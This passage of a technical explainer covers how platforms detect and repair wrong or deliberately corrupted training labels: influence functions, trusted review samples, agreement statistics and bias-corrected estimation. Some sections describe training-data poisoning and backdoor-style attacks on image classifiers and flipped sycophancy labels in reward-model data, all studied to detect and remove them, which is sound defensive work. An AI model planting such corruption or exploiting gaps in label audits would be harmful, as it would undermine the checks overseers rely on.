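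Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on labels for training chatbots in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*. People had compared pairs of answers and chosen the more helpful one. A reward model learns to predict such choices, and developers use its scores to train the chatbot. The researchers flipped 6.56% of the labels in one set of 15,000 pairs to imitate a labeller who prefers longer answers, and 4.17% in another set of 15,000 to imitate one who prefers sycophantic answers, which flatter or agree with the user.

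To find the flipped labels, they measured each training pair's influence on validation pairs with the opposite preference. For length, they used 2,629 pairs in which people had preferred the shorter answer, and for sycophancy, 171 pairs in which people had preferred the less sycophantic one. The reward model was an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.

| Ranking method | AUC, length bias | AUC, sycophancy bias |
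|---|---|---|
| Influence on the validation pairs | 0.800 | 0.711 |
| Low confidence in the label | 0.616 | 0.585 |
| Distance from the nearest validation pairs | 0.582 | 0.533 |

Confidence ranks pairs in the same order as loss, so this is a direct comparison, and influence clearly did better. The margin may overstate its advantage, because the reward model made four passes through the data and could have memorised some wrong labels. Even with influence's AUC of 0.8, a reviewer would have to check about 4,700 correct labels to find 80% of the 984 flipped for length. Using confidence, the reviewer would have to check about 9,000 correct labels.

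The choice of validation pairs mattered as much as the method. For length bias, 50 pairs gave nearly the full benefit, while for sycophancy the results levelled off at about 100. When Min and colleagues took concise validation pairs from a different dataset, the AUC for length bias fell to 0.620, about the same as for confidence. With pairs in which people had preferred the longer answer, it fell to 0.202, far worse than chance, because the flipped labels now appeared to help. A platform whose validation posts share a labeller's bias could discard the labels that contradict that bias.

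They also searched the original data, in which nobody had flipped any labels. Four people, two of them authors of the study, compared the answers again without seeing the original choices:

| Pairs reviewed | Label rejected | Label confirmed | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 most suspicious for length bias | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| 100 random pairs | 13 | 69 | 18 |
| 100 most suspicious for sycophancy bias | 55 | 36 | 9 |
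| 100 random pairs from the sycophancy data | 33 | 59 | 8 |

Influence therefore also found doubtful labels that people had made themselves, though some of the rejected labels may reflect honest disagreement. Its advantage over random selection was much greater for length than for sycophancy.

Reversing the suspicious labels and retraining gave mixed results. In the length experiment, reversing 9.84% of all labels raised accuracy on the concise pairs from 49.9% to 64.1%, but lowered it from 44.9% to 38.1% on pairs in which people had preferred the longer answer. The model trained on the original labels scored 58.5% on the concise pairs and 41.8% on the others, so the correction had gone too far and created a preference for short answers. Even that model was right on only about 49% of the two sets combined, no better than guessing, so this experiment is a poor test of the final model. Results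 were better in the sycophancy experiment, where accuracy over both validation sets rose from 64% to 70%, compared with 68% for the model trained on the original labels.

The same scores can help a labeller improve. In a simulation, Min and colleagues gave an expert and a novice different rules for weighing an answer's correctness, coherence, complexity and length. The novice labelled 8,218 pairs and the expert 432. Adjusting the novice's rule based on which of the novice's labels helped or hurt on the expert's pairs raised the two labellers' agreement, initially about 73%, by 15.8%. The simulation assumed that both people perceived every answer identically and differed only in their priorities, so a real moderator would be harder to correct.

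Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026) studied label errors that all go in one direction in *Detecting Labeling Bias Using Influence Functions*. They trained a small network to distinguish 4s from 9s in MNIST after relabelling 20% of the 9s as 4s. They then averaged each training image's influence over all the test images that the network got wrong. A suitable threshold on this average flagged nearly 90% of the false 4s and only 0.4% of the correctly labelled images. About 1,190 of the 11,791 images had false labels, so roughly 96% of the flagged labels would be wrong.

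Wrong labels were much harder to identify in chest X-rays. Jørgensen and colleagues took 20% of the scans that showed fluid around the lungs and labelled them as showing none. These scans again tended to have more harmful influence, but so did many correctly labelled ones. Three of the ten most harmful training scans for one misclassified patient had wrong labels. The researchers suggest that the larger network may not have learned the images well, and that using only its last layer oversimplified the calculation.

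In both experiments, the labels were wrong in only one direction, as when a moderator approves violating posts, but the errors were spread at random across all the 9s or all the affected scans. Neither experiment tested a more selective pattern, such as a labeller who approves threats only when they contain a certain slang term. The method also needs a correctly labelled test set to identify which predictions are mistakes.

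### Cost and reliability in large networks

The full Hessian is a table with one row and one column for every parameter. For a model with 100 million parameters, it would have 10 quadrillion entries, so all practical methods use shortcuts. Some calculate *H*⁻¹*g_t* through repeated small corrections, without writing out the table, though Zhu and Cangelosi note that this often takes thousands of steps. Others keep only the diagonal of the table, or only the part for the network's last layer. EK-FAC handles each layer separately and builds that layer's part of the Hessian from two much smaller tables.

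Storing the gradients also takes a lot of space. In the experiments by Min and colleagues, the gradient for one pair of answers took up 160 megabytes, although they trained only 42 million of the model's parameters. Gradients for 100,000 pairs would take up 15.6 terabytes. They compressed each gradient to about 65,000 numbers in a way that roughly preserves the products between gradients, which reduced the total to 24.4 gigabytes. Processing 100,000 pairs then took about 11 hours instead of 29, and detection was about as accurate as before. Once the compressed gradients are stored, measuring influence on a new set of validation posts takes only a minute or two, so a platform could test several suspicions quickly.

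The bigger concern is that the estimates may be wrong. The derivation assumes that training has reached a single lowest point of the loss, but deep networks have many low points, and engineers often stop training early. Koh and Liang tested a small network of 2,616 parameters that had not finished training. For the 100 most influential images, the predicted and actual effects of removal had a correlation of 0.86. Brophy and colleagues describe the approximation as typically poor for larger models.

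Zhu and Cangelosi measured the accuracy of influence scores by training models on 100 random halves of each dataset and comparing the models' outputs with those the scores predicted. The rank correlation (1 is perfect, 0 is useless) was 0.50 on MNIST and 0.43 on photographs of food, for which they used a larger network. These scores can help a reviewer decide which labels to read first, but they are too rough for deleting labels automatically.

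Some of the noise comes from comparing posts in different classes. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2023) found in *Class based Influence Functions for Error Detection* that a correct example almost always helps other correct examples of its own class, while its effect on other classes is usually close to zero and can be helpful or harmful. As the model grows more confident, the products between classes shrink quickly, and a small change can reverse their sign. A mislabelled example mainly hurts correct examples of its true class.

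Their remedy is to average a training example's influence over each class of trusted examples separately and keep the lowest average. For a threat labelled "harmless", the lowest would be the average over trusted violations, which excludes the noise from trusted harmless posts. With random label errors in film reviews, sentence pairs and other text data, this method found more errors and gave steadier results than a single average, with no extra computation. It did not help when the researchers scaled all gradients to the same length, because wrong labels tend to have unusually large gradients and scaling removes that difference.

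### Starting from a discovered failure

A platform often learns about an error from one post, such as a threat that the classifier allowed and a user then reported. An engineer can measure how much each training example influenced the classifier's decision on that post, then read the examples that contributed most to the error first.

Koh and Liang demonstrated this with a model that predicted whether diabetic patients would return to hospital. The data covered about 20,000 patients but only 24 children under ten, three of whom had returned. The researchers removed 20 of the children who had not returned, so three of the remaining four had, and the model then made wrong predictions for many children in the test set. The cause was hard to find from the model's weights, since 14 of the 127 patient features had a larger weight than the one for being a child. But when Koh and Liang traced one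 wrong prediction back to the training data, the four children had 30 to 40 times as much influence on it as the next most influential patient.

Three of those children had pushed the prediction the wrong way, although their labels were correct. The problem was that the data lacked the other 20 children. Fixing a mistake may therefore depend more on adding similar examples than on relabelling the influential ones. A moderator who traces a wrongful removal to three correctly labelled threats should look for missing harmless posts before changing any labels.

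Tracing is harder in deep networks, especially after a deliberate attack. In *Δ-Influence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) corrupted between 0.25% and 1% of the training images in two photograph collections, using three attacks. Two attacks changed labels and added a pattern to the images, and the third altered only the images. The researchers started from one test image that the network misclassified because of the attack, flagged the training images that seemed responsible, deleted them and retrained the network. They counted an attack as removed if it then succeeded less than 5% of the time.

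Influence estimates from EK-FAC removed the attack in only three of the six combinations of attack and dataset. At most 3.2% of the images they flagged were corrupted. In one case they flagged all 500 corrupted images, but they must have flagged about 17,000 of the 50,000 training images to do so. Deleting that much good data makes the network less accurate.

The new method, Δ-Influence, measures how each training image's influence changes when the engineer gives the misclassified image a random label and blurs, rotates or recolours it. These changes break the link between the corrupted training images and the mistake, so the corrupted images' influence drops consistently, while the clean images' influence shows no clear trend. Δ-Influence removed the attack in all six cases and hardly lowered accuracy on ordinary images. Only 2% to 37% of the images it flagged were corrupted, so a flag is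 not evidence that a particular image is corrupted.

Finding every corrupted example was sometimes unnecessary. In one case, Δ-Influence caught only 19.4% of the corrupted images, and its AUC was 0.38, worse than chance. Yet deleting the images it flagged reduced the attack's success rate to zero, while deleting the other 80.6% of the corrupted images left it at 100%. That attack had not changed any labels, and a few images caused nearly all the damage. In the running example, every wrong label does equal damage, so removing a fifth of them would not be enough.

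The results also depend on which images the trace starts from. In the same case, when Li and colleagues started from a corrupted training image instead of a misclassified test image, the attack remained fully intact. Starting from several misclassified images also works better than starting from one. On a set of larger photographs, the share of flagged images that were corrupted rose from 49% with one misclassified image to 67% with five. A moderation team that finds one missed threat should therefore collect a few more of the same kind before tracing them.

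A platform that records who made each label can add up influence by account, although neither the hospital example nor the image attacks involved labellers. Suppose again that one labeller handles half the slang slice and five colleagues handle 100 posts each, all assigned at random. With the products from the table above, the labeller's 500 "harmless" labels have a total influence of −120 on a missed threat. Each colleague has 80 "violating" labels and 20 "harmless" ones, for a total of +24. The labeller's total stands out, even though no single product can distinguish a wrong "harmless" label from a correct one.

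As with disagreement rates, this comparison is fair only if posts are assigned to labellers at random. If one labeller handled the whole slice, there would be no colleagues to compare them with, but the harmful influence would still come from one account's labels on posts with the slang term, and a second person could review those labels.

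## Checking labels against a trusted sample

Influence scores made it possible to identify a labeller who had marked a whole slice of the data "harmless", but only because the validation posts were correctly labelled. Those correct labels have to come from a trusted sample, which reviewers label independently of the training data and more carefully.

### Building the sample

The labeller under suspicion must have no influence over which posts enter the sample. A sample of successful appeals, for example, would never include a threat that the labeller marked as acceptable. Staff should draw at random from all labelled posts. If they want extra posts from a particular group, they should define the group by something the labeller doesn't control, such as the words in the post, rather than by a topic tag the labeller assigned. They should draw the sample after the labels are final, so that nobody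 can take special care when labelling those posts, and record each post's chance of selection, which is needed for the corrections described below.

The reviewers should come from outside the team whose work they check. They apply the written policy and name the clause behind each decision. They need the current policy to clean training data, but to judge a labeller's conduct they need the policy in force at the time. They should see the post in context, including any comment it replies to, but not the original label, the labeller's name or the classifier's score, any of which could sway them.

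At least two reviewers label each post, and a senior adjudicator settles their disagreements. If the adjudicator looks only at disagreements, mistakes the reviewers share will go uncorrected. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, recommend also adjudicating some of the agreed posts, selected with a known probability. Suppose two reviewers label 500 posts and disagree on 60. The adjudicator could review all 60, plus a random 44 of the 440 agreed posts. Each sampled post represents ten agreed posts, so two mistakes among the 44 would suggest about 20 among the 440.

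Only a few people should know which posts are in the sample, so that a saboteur cannot label those posts correctly and corrupt the rest. The posts must also stay out of the training data, or the classifier may memorise their labels and appear more accurate than it is.

### Testing labellers and rechecking their work

A platform can mix posts with trusted labels into a labeller's queue, without identifying them, and count the labeller's mistakes on them. One trusted label can test hundreds of labellers. *On the state of reporting in crowdsourcing experiments* (2021) lists what researchers should report about such known-answer tests: how they selected the posts, how often workers saw them, and what score led to exclusion.

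*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) recommends using from a few tens to a hundred test posts, because labellers can game a smaller test. The answers must also be certain. If informed people would split evenly on a post, a wrong answer doesn't show whether the labeller thought about it or guessed. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) cites a rule of thumb that the number of test posts should be the square root of the number of labels a worker supplies, so 100 for someone who labels 10,000 posts. It also warns that workers notice and flag test posts when a small pool is reused.

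These numbers work better for finding careless workers than for finding one blind spot. In the running example, 1% of posts contain the slang term, so 100 test posts drawn from the whole dataset would include about one. A labeller who approves every threat containing that term, but makes no other mistakes, would score about 99%. If staff include ten such threats in the test, the labeller gets all ten wrong. Using only posts whose correct label is certain also excludes borderline posts, so a labeller could pass the test and still decide every borderline case in one group's favour.

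In blind relabelling, reviewers take a random selection of a labeller's finished posts and label them again without seeing the first decision. The labeller cannot recognise or prepare for the check, and the sample reflects the posts they handled, including those from a specialist queue. Blind relabelling costs more than known-answer tests because each new label checks only one old one. Known-answer tests are therefore better for routine monitoring, while relabelling is better for judging the data that will train a classifier.

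Staff also use the relabelled posts to compare slices. For each slice, they calculate the share of violations originally labelled as harmless and the share of harmless posts originally labelled as violations. They keep the two rates separate because a labeller may be too lenient on one kind of post and too strict on another.

### How many posts to check

Suppose that in a dataset of 100,000 posts, one labeller marks all 1,000 posts in the slang slice "harmless", 800 of them wrongly. Labellers make ordinary errors on 5% of the other posts. A random sample of 500 posts would contain about five from the slice, about four of them mislabelled, and about 25 ordinary errors from the other posts.

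A 95% confidence interval shows how far chance could have moved such a result. It comes from a procedure that captures the true value in about 95% of repeated samples. For a share *s* in a sample of *n* posts, the usual approximation is

*s* ± 1.96 √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*).

| Sample | Systematic errors expected | Ordinary errors expected | Share of labels wrong | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
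| 500 posts from the whole dataset | 4 | 25 | 5.8% | 3.8% to 7.8% |
| 50 posts from the slang slice | 40 | 0 | 80% | 69% to 91% |

The interval for the larger sample includes 5%, so a platform with only ordinary errors could get the same result. Narrowing the interval to 0.8 points either way would take about 3,300 posts, and staff still wouldn't know where the extra errors were. The 50 posts from the slice show that its error rate is well above 5%. The approximation is rough for samples this small, but an exact calculation gives an interval of 66% to 90%, which leads to the same conclusion.

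A sample with no errors can still come from a slice that has some. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance that *n* random posts contain no error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a *p* of about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. If 50 random posts from the slice contain no errors, its error rate could still be as high as 6%, or 60 wrong labels. That is far fewer than the 300 that would lower the slice's score to the threshold of 0.5.

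Finding no wrong labels in 500 posts from the whole dataset would be less reassuring, because the error rate could still be 0.6%. That would mean 600 wrong labels, all of which could be in the slice. To rule out 300 wrong labels this way, staff would need to check 1,000 posts from the whole dataset and find no errors. If they sampled from the slice instead, nine correctly labeled posts would be enough, because if 300 of the slice's labels (30%) were wrong, the chance of drawing nine correct ones would be only 4%.

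### Testing many slices

A platform usually has many slices to check, and some will look suspicious by chance. Suppose staff check 50 posts in each of 200 slices and investigate any slice with six or more errors. If ordinary errors run at 5%, an uncorrupted slice has a 3.8% chance of reaching six, so staff would investigate about eight of the 200 even if none were corrupted.

The simplest correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable chance of a false alarm by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm across the 200 tests below 5%, each test may have only a 0.025% chance of one, which raises the threshold from six errors to ten. The slang slice, with 40 errors, still exceeds it. But a slice with 20% of its labels wrong would reach ten errors only 56% of the time, compared with 95% for six errors.

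Staff can avoid much of that loss by keeping the lower bar and drawing 50 new posts from every slice that reaches it. On average, 0.3 healthy slices would reach the bar both times, while the slice with a 20% error rate would do so 91% of the time. Rechecking the eight healthy slices takes about 400 labels on top of the 10,000 in the first round.

All this assumes that someone has already thought of the slice to check. To find slices that nobody suspects, staff can start by comparing error rates by labeller account, vendor, queue, shift, post language and policy version, which the platform already records. They can also use a program to group posts by features that don't depend on the labels, then compare error rates between the groups.

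The random sample of 500 can also be sliced by word. It should contain about five slang posts, four of them with wrong labels. If there were only ordinary errors, the chance of at least four errors in five posts would be about 1 in 33,000. Even after a correction for testing 1,000 different words, that chance is only 3%, so a program that counts errors by word could find the slang term without anyone suggesting it. This would take some luck, because a sample with only two or three slang posts would not be enough.

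Any pattern found by searching needs to be tested on new posts, because the search selects whatever looks worst. For the slang term, another 50 posts from the slice would be enough. Part of every trusted sample should come from the whole dataset, so that posts outside the known slices have some chance of being checked.

### Why high agreement is not enough

Many teams summarise a comparison with trusted labels in one number, Cohen's kappa:

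κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

*LLMs for Qualitative Data Analysis Fail on Security-specific Comments in Human Experiments* (2026) quotes a common guideline that calls values above 0.8 "almost perfect".

Ignoring ordinary errors, the labels in the running example mark 9.2% of posts as violations, when the correct figure is 10%, and match the correct labels on 99.2% of posts. Agreement by chance would be 0.092 × 0.10 + 0.908 × 0.90, or 82.6%, so kappa is (0.992 − 0.826)/(1 − 0.826) = 0.95. These labels count as almost perfect under the guideline, yet a classifier trained on them passes every threat that contains the slang term. If the 800 errors were instead spread at random over all violations, kappa would be the same, but the classifier would still flag those threats.

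*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) supplements kappa with counts of errors in each direction and the difference between the two flag rates. In the running example, these figures would show that every label error is a missed violation, but not which violations were missed.

Yue and Vance proved that even a high kappa guarantees little about a trend calculated from the labels. They wanted to measure the trend in toxicity across a thread, which falls slightly under the crowd's labels. A labeller with a kappa of 0.9 who flags as many comments as the crowd could report any trend from a fall of 1.30 percentage points per level of reply to a rise of 1.65. With a kappa of 0.5, the trend could be anywhere from a fall of 3.02 points to a rise of 7.12.

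Kappa and the flag rate together determine how many comments the labeller misses and how many it wrongly flags, but not which ones. The steepest rise occurs when the false flags are as deep in the threads as possible and the misses are as near the top as possible, and the steepest fall occurs when these positions are reversed. Likewise, when a platform compares two dialects, all of a labeller's errors could fall on one of them.

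Less perfectly arranged errors can also mislead. In an example from the same paper, 10% of comments are toxic at every depth. The labeller finds 80% of the toxic comments at each depth, but wrongly flags 5% of the harmless comments at the top of a thread and one percentage point more at each level below. Since 90% of comments are harmless, the labeller, whose kappa is 0.58, reports that toxicity rises by 0.9 percentage points per level when it is actually constant.

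A standard remedy is to measure the labeller's overall catch rate and false flag rate on a random sample, then divide the reported trend by the difference between the two rates. This works if the error rates are the same everywhere, because such errors only shrink a trend. If the error rates vary with thread structure, the division enlarges the distortion. The remedy increased the upward trend in Claude Haiku's labels from 0.93 to 2.02 points per level.

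These results show what could happen, but in practice higher agreement usually helped. In six of the seven datasets Yue and Vance used, labellers with a higher kappa tended to distort the depth trend less, and no labeller with a kappa of at least 0.6 reversed the sign of a trend. But in every dataset, the labeller that agreed most with people distorted at least one of the statistics by more than three standard errors. Kappa can rule out a poor labeller, but the slices that matter still need to be checked.

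### Correcting a statistic with trusted labels

If a platform wants one particular number, such as the share of posts that break the rules, it can combine its many cheap labels with a few trusted ones. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the simplest version. The estimate is

(average cheap label over all *N* posts) − (average of cheap label minus trusted label over the *n* sampled posts),

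with "violating" as 1 and "harmless" as 0. The second term measures the cheap labels' error on the trusted sample and removes it from the total.

In the running example, 9.2% of the cheap labels are "violating". In the trusted sample of 500 random posts, about four violating posts are wrongly labelled "harmless", so the average difference (cheap minus trusted) is −0.8 points, and subtracting it gives a corrected estimate of 10.0%. If the cheap labels have no ordinary errors, the 95% interval is about 0.8 points either way. An estimate from the 500 trusted labels alone would also centre on 10%, but its interval would be 2.6 points either way, so the cheap labels make the estimate more precise even though some of them are systematically wrong.

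Design-based supervised learning, or DSL, extends the correction to samples in which some posts had a higher chance of selection than others. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, first train a model to predict the trusted label from the cheap label and other information. They then replace each post's label with

*ỹ* = *g* + (*R*/π)(*y* − *g*),

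where *g* is the prediction, *y* is the trusted label, π is the post's known chance of selection, and *R* is 1 if the post is in the sample and 0 otherwise.

A violating post might have a prediction of 0.2 and a 1% chance of selection. If it is in the sample, *ỹ* is 0.2 + 100 × 0.8 = 80.2. If it isn't, *ỹ* is 0.2. The average over many draws is 0.01 × 80.2 + 0.99 × 0.2 = 1, which is the correct label. Any other prediction would give the same average, so a bad labeller or model can make the estimate less precise but cannot bias it. This holds only if every post has some chance of selection and staff know what that chance was.

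The corrected values these methods produce are right only on average. In the running example, neither 80.2 nor 0.2 is a usable label for the post. The values can be used to certify a statistic, such as the share of violations in a slice, but not to identify which individual labels are wrong. A platform would learn that its labels miss about 0.8% of all posts, but it would still have to find those 800 posts.

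Cheap labels can need this correction even when they look accurate. In a simulation by Egami and colleagues, labels that were 90% accurate produced 95% intervals that contained the true value only 40% of the time. They also tested DSL on 500 real texts labelled for toxicity. A language model labelled 56.6% of the texts correctly and misstated the share of toxic texts by 34.8 percentage points. With 100 trusted labels, DSL removed the bias, and its intervals contained the true share 94.8% of the time. But its typical error was 4.9 points, compared with 5.0 for the 100 trusted labels alone, so labels this inaccurate do no harm after correction but add almost no precision.

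Adding cheap labels to a trusted sample sometimes makes the estimate worse. *PPI++* (2023), a refinement of prediction-powered inference, weights the cheap labels and sets the weight close to zero if they are uninformative. The paper claimed that the resulting intervals always improve on those from trusted labels alone. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) showed that this holds only for large samples, because the method has to estimate the weight from the same scarce trusted labels. For normally distributed data with *n* trusted labels, PPI++ helps only if the correlation between cheap and trusted labels exceeds 1/√(*n* − 2), which is about 0.14 when *n* is 50. Using the same labels to set the weight and calculate the estimate also tends to make the intervals too narrow.

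If one labeller marked every post in a slice "harmless", those labels contain no information about which posts are violations, so no method can use them to reduce the number of trusted labels needed there.

*Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (Audinet de Pieuchon et al., 2025) used four datasets to compare how well DSL and prediction-powered inference estimate the relationship between text features and an outcome, such as whether a post was offensive. On average, both methods did better than expert labels alone, and DSL usually did best. On a misinformation dataset, however, DSL did worse than expert labels alone at every sample size, and the researchers could not explain why. They used at least 200 expert labels because both methods became unstable with fewer.

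### Choosing the posts that matter most

Yue and Vance's method, Threadsafe, uses the same kind of correction and concentrates on which posts to send to reviewers. It applies to any statistic that is a weighted sum of the correct labels. For such a statistic, they prove that the most precise design samples each post with a probability proportional to

|*w*| √(*p*(1 − *p*)),

where *w* is the post's weight in the statistic and *p* is the predicted probability that reviewers will call it a violation. The square root is largest when *p* is 0.5, so reviewers get the posts that count most and are hardest to predict.

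Suppose a platform wants to know how much more common violations are among slang posts than among the rest. Each of the 1,000 slang posts has a weight of 1/1,000, and each of the 99,000 others has a weight of −1/99,000. If all the posts are equally hard to predict, a slang post is 99 times as likely to be selected as any other post, and a budget of 500 labels is split into 250 for slang posts and 250 for the rest. A uniform sample of 500 would contain about five slang posts.

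Nobody knows *p* in advance, so Threadsafe estimates it in stages. It uses 10% of the budget for a pilot sample, fits a model that predicts the trusted labels, and collects the remaining labels in four equal waves, refitting the model before each. A model fitted to a few hundred labels could make confident but wrong predictions about a slice and send hardly any of it to reviewers. To prevent this, Threadsafe pulls uncertain predictions towards 0.5 and draws at least 10% of each wave uniformly.

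The tests used datasets in which every comment already had a human label. These labels were hidden, and each method could request some of them. Each combination of method, budget and labeller went through 500 simulated audits. Coverage is the share of audits in which a 95% interval contained the true value. The lowest figures, in brackets, are for the worst combination of labeller, dataset and statistic.

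| Method | Coverage with 250 labels | Coverage with 1,000 to 8,000 labels | Width of Threadsafe's interval relative to this method's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threadsafe | 94.9% (92%) | 94.9% (92%) | 1 |
| DSL | 93.1% (79%) | 94.4% (87%) | 0.75 |
| PPI++ | 89.1% (55%) | 93.8% (68%) | 0.63 |
| Trusted labels alone | 90.3% (59%) | 94.2% (80%) | 0.51 |

The widths are medians for trends across threads and conversation sizes, with 1,000 to 8,000 labels. DSL would need about 1.8 times as many labels to match an interval 0.75 times as wide as its own. The gap comes from how the posts were chosen, not from a better correction. DSL used the same prediction model in this test but sampled uniformly, although its formula allows unequal sampling probabilities. PPI++ failed worst on statistics that depended heavily on a few comments in small threads, which a uniform sample of 250 rarely includes. Rare subsets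 of moderation data pose the same difficulty.

Threadsafe also performed well with artificial labellers designed to make it fail. One gave the correct label to comments near the top of a thread and the opposite label to those further down. Across five artificial labellers, Threadsafe's coverage averaged 95.5%, with a minimum of 91.4%, while PPI++'s coverage fell as low as 80.0%.

The number of reviewers per post also affects the width of the intervals. When each trusted label was one person's fresh judgement, the intervals were 1.53 times as wide as with settled labels. Using the majority judgement of three people reduced this ratio to 1.16. Adding two more people only when the first three disagreed reduced it to 1.07 and required an average of 3.6 people per post.

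Measuring small effects precisely still takes many trusted labels. For the trend across threads, the typical interval extended 1.34 points either way with 250 labels, 0.54 with 1,000 and 0.16 with 8,000. A thousand labels were therefore enough to rule out the rise found with Haiku's labels, but even 8,000 were too few to distinguish the slight fall found with the crowd's labels from no trend. Each interval also covers a single statistic, so a platform that certifies 200 slices has to correct for the number of tests here too. The estimate is exactly unbiased only for weighted sums. The share of a slice's "harmless" labels that are wrong is such a sum, because the platform knows how many "harmless" labels there are. The estimated share of violations that the labels miss has a small bias, because its denominator, the total number of violations, is unknown.

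### When the trusted sample is wrong

Every method in this section treats the trusted labels as correct. If the reviewers share the labeller's bias, the estimates will be wrong, and a narrow interval will make them look reliable.

Chew and Williams used simulations with 50,000 items to measure the effect of reviewers' mistakes. Two reviewers labelled a random tenth of the items, and both were more likely to err on hard ones. The researchers then estimated how strongly a feature of the items was related to their true labels, which they had set at 1. When they corrected the automatic labels with the reviewers' labels, the estimate was too low by between 0.41 and 0.85, and none of the 95% intervals contained the true value in 1,000 runs. Taking the majority of the two reviewers didn't help, because their mistakes coincided. But the reviewers' estimate of the overall share of positive items was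 off by less than one percentage point, probably because mistakes in the two directions nearly cancelled. Bias in a trusted sample may therefore show up only when different groups of items are checked separately.

Adjudicating a random sample of the reviewed items restored coverage to 94–96%. A combined estimate that also used the reviewers' other labels reduced the typical error by 10–17% in the easier settings, but barely reduced it when the reviewers were poor. However, the estimate will still be biased if the adjudicator is.

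A compromised reviewer is easier to deal with than a shared bias if staff assign posts at random. Suppose five reviewers check 50 slang posts, 40 of them violations, with two reviewers to a post, and one of the five has taken money to pass threats. That reviewer will see about 16 of the violations and disagree with an honest partner on every one. If two of the five are corrupt, they will be paired with each other on only about four violations, and about 24 will still produce a disagreement. An adjudicator who sees which accounts keep losing these disputes can identify both. Corrupt reviewers escape notice only if they control the adjudicator or most of the panel.

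When the whole panel has learned the same misreading, there are no disputes to examine. One option is to have a second panel label the same posts. Its members should have different training and include people who use the dialect or slang in question. If the panels differ mainly on one slice of the posts, at least one of them is misapplying the policy there. Another option, which doesn't require trusted labels, is to test the reviewers with matched pairs of posts, much as Yue and Vance swapped pronouns. A reviewer who flags a threat in ordinary words but passes the same threat in slang is inconsistent.

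The people who wrote the policy can also compose posts that clearly break or follow each clause, so the correct labels are known before any reviewer sees the posts. These posts are usually simpler than real ones, so they are better for testing whether reviewers understand a rule than whether they can apply it to hard cases. Their labels also depend on how the policy writers interpret the policy. If that reading is biased, a trusted sample can show only that the labels being checked follow that reading.

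## Repairing the data and deciding whether to release the model

After a trusted sample exposes an error, the platform has to correct the training data and decide whether the retrained classifier is fit to use. Suppose a user reports a threat that contains the slang term from the running example and that the classifier passed. An engineer traces the mistake to a similar training post that one labeller marked "harmless". The platform now knows of one doubtful label but doesn't know how many more there are.

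### Confirming the error and finding its extent

The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework* (2026), an industry guide, includes a sample playbook for poisoned training data. In the playbook, software scans the data for unusual labels or shifts, then a person reviews the results and judges whether poisoning is likely. The playbook ends there, before investigators determine how far the problem extends.

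Reviewers should first judge the suspicious training post blind, mixed in with ordinary posts so that they can't tell which one is in doubt. If they reject its label, staff can draw random samples from four groups of posts and have reviewers judge those blind too. Suppose the labeller handled half the slang slice, ordinary errors affect about 5% of labels, and staff check 50 posts from each group. The expected number of wrong labels depends on the cause:

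| Posts checked | One labeller misreads the slang | The whole team misreads the slang | One labeller is careless with everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| This labeller's slang posts | 40 | 40 | 15 |
| This labeller's other posts | 2 or 3 | 2 or 3 | 15 |
| Colleagues' slang posts | 2 or 3 | 40 | 2 or 3 |
| Colleagues' other posts | 2 or 3 | 2 or 3 | 2 or 3 |

If staff checked only this labeller's slang posts, they would find 40 errors in each of the first two cases and might blame one person for a fault in the team's training. The cause also determines which labels need repair: 500 slang posts in the first case, the entire slice in the second, and all of the labeller's work in the third.

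The search should include reposts, variant spellings of the term and any labels that the error produced indirectly. If an earlier classifier learned from these labels and then labelled other posts, or if an engineer used some of the labels as examples in a language model's prompt, the same error may appear under a different account.

None of this establishes a motive. Bursztein warns against assuming that the person who benefits from abuse is responsible for it, because attackers have boosted other people's legitimate content to cover their tracks or to get innocent users punished. Engineers needn't wait for the inquiry into the labeller's conduct before repairing the data, because the repair is the same whatever the motive.

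Meanwhile, the classifier is still letting threats through. Bursztein recommends that companies decide in advance whom to call and prepare a way to delay or halt processing while engineers debug a classifier. In this case, the platform could send every new post containing the term to reviewers outside the original team.

### Keeping the evidence

Overwriting a wrong label destroys the record of what the labeller did. Before changing anything, staff should copy the labels, the list of posts used in each training run, the trained classifier with its saved checkpoints, and the logs of which labeller received which post. Each label's record should include the labeller's account, the time, the policy version and the post as the labeller saw it. If a language model supplied the label, the record should also include the model's version and the prompt.

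Reviewers can record each correction as a new entry beside the old one, with their name and the policy clause that applied. This lets an investigator see whether the labeller's errors began on a particular date, perhaps just after a change in the policy or the prompt. It also lets engineers undo a repair that makes the classifier worse.

### Relabelling, deleting and downweighting

Staff can relabel the doubtful posts, delete them from the training data, or downweight them, which means multiplying their loss by a number below 1 so they count less. The table applies each repair to the slang slice, where 80% of posts are violations and the labeller marked everything "harmless". With correct labels, the slice would score 0.80.

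| Repair to this labeller's slang posts | Posts to review | Score if the labeller handled half the slice | Score if the labeller handled all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Relabel them all | 500 or 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Relabel a random 200 and delete the rest | 200 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Delete them all | 0 | 0.80 | 0.09 |
| Give each a quarter of its normal weight | 0 | 0.64 | 0.00 |

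Relabelling works in both cases but takes the most work. If two people each spend a minute on every post, the 1,000-post slice takes about 33 hours, plus time to settle disagreements. That is manageable, but a slice of 100,000 posts would take more than 3,000 hours.

Deleting the labeller's labels does little harm when other people have labelled a random half of the slice, because their 500 posts contain the right mixture of threats and jokes. The platform loses 100 correct labels along with the 400 wrong ones. When the labeller handled the whole slice, deletion removes the only examples of the term, so the classifier learns nothing about it. The classifier then gives slang posts the same score as all other posts, 0.09, and still misses every threat.

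Relabelling a random part of the slice is a useful compromise. Two hundred posts chosen at random and labelled correctly have the right proportion of violations, but the experiments in *Fragile Giants* suggest that a real classifier may not learn from so few. If so, staff can add newly collected slang posts.

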